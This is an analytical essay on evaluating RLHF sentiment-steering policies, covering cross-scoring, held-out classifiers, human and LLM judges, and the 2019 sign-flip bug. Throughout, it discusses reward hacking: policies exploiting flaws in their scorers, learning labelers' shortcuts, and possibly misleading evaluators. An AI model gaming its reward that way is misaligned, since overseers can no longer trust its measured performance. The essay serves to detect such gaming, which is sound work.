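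Checking the scorer before training doesn't show whether the training will work. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. In one experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the reward model with the highest validation loss, and so the worst predictions on held-out comparisons, was not over-optimized, while some with lower losses were. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers therefore usually judge a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and evaluating what the policy writes. The result also depends on the algorithm, the network and the amount of compute, and it isn't clear which of these matters most.

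### When the training scorer is a fair test

In their IMDb experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used the same classifier to choose the preferred reviews and to score the policies. Every 100 training steps, they computed each policy's average score on test openings and its KL divergence from the base model.

Comparing the algorithms by the classifier's score was fair, because their task was by definition to raise that score. Concluding that DPO produces more positive reviews than PPO also requires assuming that the classifier scores these policies' reviews accurately.

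The same paper used GPT-4 as the judge for summaries and chatbot answers, where no program defines the goal, and checked some of GPT-4's verdicts against people's.

### A scorer kept out of training

Researchers can instead test with a held-out scorer, one that never supplied the reward. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) used a reward model to steer a language model's choice of words during generation, without reinforcement learning. They trained the reward model on Amazon reviews and SST sentences, then measured the share of positive continuations with a separate DistilBERT classifier. Their comparison also includes PPO and Quark, which they describe as training on feedback from the evaluation pipeline, an advantage the other methods lacked.

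A separate classifier used to check the results can share errors with the one that supplied the reward. Two classifiers trained on different reviews both learn to associate words of approval with the label "positive", so both may give a high score to "I love this whole room" in the middle of a tense scene. Training makes text that the reward classifier misjudges more common, including text that the second classifier also misjudges.

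A simple example shows the size of this effect. Suppose each classifier's score is the sum of the text's true happiness, an error common to both classifiers and an error of its own. All three are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If selecting texts by the first score raises that score by 4 points on average, true happiness rises by 2 points and the shared error by 1. The second classifier then shows a gain of 3 points, which is closer to the truth than the first classifier's 4 but still one and a half times the real improvement. If each classifier's error were entirely its own, the second would show a gain of 2.

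A scorer also stops being held out once researchers use it to make decisions. Suppose they save 20 equally good versions of a policy, and the average VADER scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest-scoring version will look about 0.04 better than the average one. Researchers who choose a version or a value of β this way need another scorer, or people, for the final test.

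### Cross-scoring

Researchers with several scorers can train one policy on each, then score every policy with every scorer. Scoring takes little compute compared with training. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) uses a simpler version to look for over-optimization in image generators, training on one image score and testing on another.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is a policy's gain over the base model, divided by the standard deviation of the scorer's scores on the base model's continuations so that the columns are comparable.

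| Policy trained on | Gain on preference reward model | Gain on sentiment classifier | Gain on VADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | **2.0** | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sentiment classifier | 1.1 | **2.1** | 1.0 |
| VADER | 0.1 | 0.2 | **2.2** |

The bold cells on the diagonal repeat what the reward curves showed during training, so only the other cells add information. The policy trained on VADER made the largest gain on its own scorer and almost none on the other two, which suggests that it learned to write texts that VADER overrates.

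Low numbers outside the diagonal aren't always a sign of gaming, because two scorers can simply measure different things. To find out what to expect, researchers can compute the correlation c between two scorers on the base model's continuations before any training. If the two scores are jointly normal and training reaches the best policy, then

gain on the other scorer = c × gain on the training scorer

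If VADER has a correlation of 0.5 with each of the learned scorers, the policy trained on VADER should have gained about 1.1 on both, but it gained 0.1 and 0.2. The other two policies raised VADER's score by about half as much as the score they were trained on, as the formula predicts (see the VADER column). VADER and the learned scorers therefore agree reasonably well on the texts those two policies write, but they disagree on the texts written by the policy trained on VADER.

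*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applies a similar test to text. It guides generation with one reward model and evaluates the results with another, trained on different human preferences. Text generated with the paper's adjusted reward scored 3.40 on the second model, compared with 3.20 for the unadjusted reward. The paper also measures how much its reward models disagree by comparing their rankings of ten responses to each prompt. It predicts smaller gains when the guiding model's preferences are more distinctive.

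VADER is useful in such a table even to someone who would never train on it. It can score every continuation during training with very little computation, and its mistakes come from a word list rather than from the labels used to train the learned scorers. Its scores also stay the same from year to year. Troshin and colleagues had to rerun the toxicity tests of earlier methods because the commercial classifier used in them can change over time. If a reward model's score keeps rising while VADER's stays flat, the policy may be expressing happiness in ways a word list can't detect, or it may have started exploiting flaws in the reward model. The flat score isn't enough to distinguish between these, but it is a good reason to read some samples.

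A learned scorer can check a VADER-trained policy in the same way, and it should be good at detecting sad events told in pleasant words. But cross-scoring reveals only errors that the scorers don't share. VADER would also give "I love this whole room" a high score, because "love" has a positive score in its word list.

*CriticHack* (2026), a paper about robots, recommends also testing a reward model on coherent failures, such as performing the right action on the wrong object. For fiction, a developer could write 50 pairs of endings, each with one happy ending and one that is sad but pleasantly worded, and count how often each scorer rates the happy one higher. This would take an afternoon and could be done before training.

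### Asking people

Different scorers can make the same mistakes, so the final test needs human readers. In a good design, each reader sees an opening and one continuation from each of two policies, in random order and without the policies' names. The policies should have the same KL divergence from the base model, measured on the test openings after training, so that neither wins just because it has moved further from that model.

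Readers should answer separate questions about sentiment and coherence. The labelers in the 2019 experiment chose the happiest continuation and were not asked about coherence, so the 88 percent win rate over the base model doesn't show whether the text still made sense. Separate questions could show that one policy's text is happier in 70 percent of pairs but less coherent in 65 percent. If readers were asked only which text is better, some would judge by sentiment and others by coherence, and the result could be near 50 percent.

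Ziegler and colleagues suggest that people could also judge quality by describing what is wrong with a text. Two readers may disagree about its worst fault, but each is more likely to agree that the other's complaint is valid. In a sentiment test, the complaints would also show how a policy fails, which a win rate can't.

The judges should be people who didn't supply the training labels. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of labelers that trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how they work. In their summarization experiments, the labelers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 84 percent for news articles, even though the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers thought the human-written summaries captured the message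 better. OpenAI attributed the result to the labelers' wish to work fast, since they could quickly pick whichever summary copied from the source.

A labeler in a hurry could rate a story as happy because its characters smile. New judges might also take shortcuts, but they are less likely to take the same ones the policy learned to satisfy. They should judge at least part of the test without the original instructions, so that the results show whether ordinary readers find the stories happy as well as whether the policy satisfies the instructions.

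Some researchers have claimed that RLHF teaches models to mislead their human evaluators, because training made wrong answers more convincing without improving accuracy. A later review of their code disputes the experiments. In the question-answering task, the program had cut the stories so short that the policy usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model wasn't given the stories at all. When the reviewers reran one of the experiments with enough text and a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. They still think the risk is real. The risk is smaller for questions about mood than for questions of fact, because a story is happy if most readers find it happy, whereas an answer can convince them and still be wrong.

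Spreading the same number of judgments over several training runs also gives a more precise estimate of the average win rate, because results depend on the random seed. Suppose a policy's win rate against a fixed opponent varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points. One run judged on 1,024 openings then has a standard error of 5.2 points, nearly all of it from the seed. With five runs judged on about 205 openings each, the standard error of their average is only 2.7 points. The four extra training runs take little compute for a model the size of GPT-2.

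Readers who compare continuations in pairs, however carefully, would miss a policy that ends every story with a wedding, because they see only one of its endings at a time. To catch this, researchers can show a reader ten continuations from one policy, each of a different opening, and ask how many different things happen.

### The sign-flip incident

A code change introduced the bug that filled the 2019 policy's stories with sexually explicit text. The bug reversed the reward, which alone would usually have produced gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues say the text stayed fluent because the bug also reversed the KL penalty.

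The formulas suggest how this worked, although the paper doesn't spell it out. Reversing the whole penalized reward gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the policy for moving away from the base model. Reversing the penalty once more restores it:

R(x,y) = −r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

When the reward's sign is reversed, the best policy multiplies the base model's probabilities by exp(−r/β). It favours the continuations that the labelers would have liked least, in language that the base model could have written. Fluency and KL divergence could therefore have looked normal throughout training, and so could the reward, if the program recorded it after the reversal.

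The researchers were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggest a version of Toyota's "Andon cord", which factory workers can pull to stop the production line, so that any labeler who saw something badly wrong could stop the training. This works only if labelers see the policy's output while it trains, which they don't when they choose only among the base model's continuations, as in the main sentiment experiment.

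Someone on the project has to read samples during training. This is light work, since a run like those of 2019 has nearly 2,000 updates, and reading 20 continuations every 100 updates comes to about 400 short passages. A set of 20 has an 88 percent chance of containing an example of a fault that affects 10 percent of the output, but only an 18 percent chance if the fault affects 1 percent. It therefore helps to also read the highest-scoring continuations, where gaming of the scorer is most likely to show. Using the same openings each time makes changes easier to see.

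Training should also stop automatically if something goes wrong while people are asleep. A separate script could score samples with the original reward model and halt the run if their average score fell below the base model's. This would probably have caught the sign flip within a few updates. VADER might not have caught it, since explicit text can be full of pleasant words.

### Language models as judges

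Large language models can now answer many of the questions that researchers used to put to people, at a fraction of the cost, but few researchers check whether the answers agree with people's. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, cite an analysis in which fewer than 8 percent of text-generation studies that used a language model as a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

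One study found encouraging results when it used language models to rate sentiment. Ten people rated each of 501 machine-written sentences from 1 to 7. Ten language models then rated the same sentences, using four rating scales and three levels of detail in the prompt, which made 120 combinations of model, scale and prompt. On average, a combination's mean rating differed from the human mean by only 0.07 points, and its rating of a single sentence was off by 0.37. More detailed prompts made almost no difference. The mean rating from VADER, a rule-based scorer, was slightly closer to the human mean, differing by 0.05 points, but its errors on single sentences were larger.

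The sentences were deliberately varied in sentiment, which makes them easier to rate than several similar continuations of one passage. They also came from Grok 4.1, a general-purpose language model, rather than from a policy trained to raise a sentiment score. VADER's average error was small on these sentences but would probably be larger on text from a VADER-trained policy, because training selects the texts that VADER overrates.

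The form of the question can matter more than the choice of model. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models from 2024 to judge 213 news headlines while answering as particular survey respondents.

| Question | Headlines judged positive |
|---|---|
| Rate the headline from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive) | 39.9% |
| Is it positive or negative? (answer with a neutral letter) | 24.6% |
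| Is it positive? (yes or no) | 23.2% |
| Is it negative? (yes or no) | 59.3% |

The models tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions, so reversing the question moved the share of headlines classified as positive by 36 percentage points. The rating scale showed no significant overall bias compared with human ratings. A figure such as "60 percent positive" from a yes-or-no question therefore can't be compared with one from a scale, and a developer should judge every policy, including the base model, with the same question.

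Rating errors harm a comparison between policies only when they favour one policy. Sentiment steering is especially exposed to one such error, tone bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes it as a judge's tendency to score a positive or polite answer above a blunt one with the same facts. *BiasScope* (2026) also lists a preference for positive or negative sentiment among the biases of LLM judges. If a judge of coherence favours positive text, it will overrate the policy that writes more positively, and the test will hide some of the damage that training did to the text. A developer could measure this bias by collecting pairs of texts that people find equally coherent but unequally positive, then checking whether the judge rates the more positive text as more coherent over half the time.

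Newer judges still have such problems. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that they were prevalent even in strong judges. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that scores changed with the author named on a text. For one text, Claude's score was 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model. Blind testing is therefore as necessary for language models as for people, and a filename like "vader_policy.txt" would undermine it by revealing which scorer was used in training.

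An automatic judge can agree with people on most individual comparisons and still pick a different overall winner. Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and PPO, and people preferred DPO's 58 percent of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which summary was better, it chose DPO's only 47 percent of the time, because it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When they also asked which was more concise, the figure rose to 54 percent. Yet GPT-4 agreed with individual people slightly more often with the first prompt (70 percent) than with the second (67 percent), and two people agreed with each other 65 percent of the time. The first prompt changed the overall winner because its errors mostly favoured PPO.

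A panel of several judge models can rate sentiment more accurately than a single judge. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the sentiment ratings of three different models, the deviation from human ratings fell by 37 percent. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a panel can't by itself expose an error that all its members make. For example, if every judge rates a bleak story as happy because it ends by claiming that everyone was happier than ever, only a human reader will catch the error. The human check should therefore use the trained policies' own continuations,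 particularly those that the whole panel scored highly.
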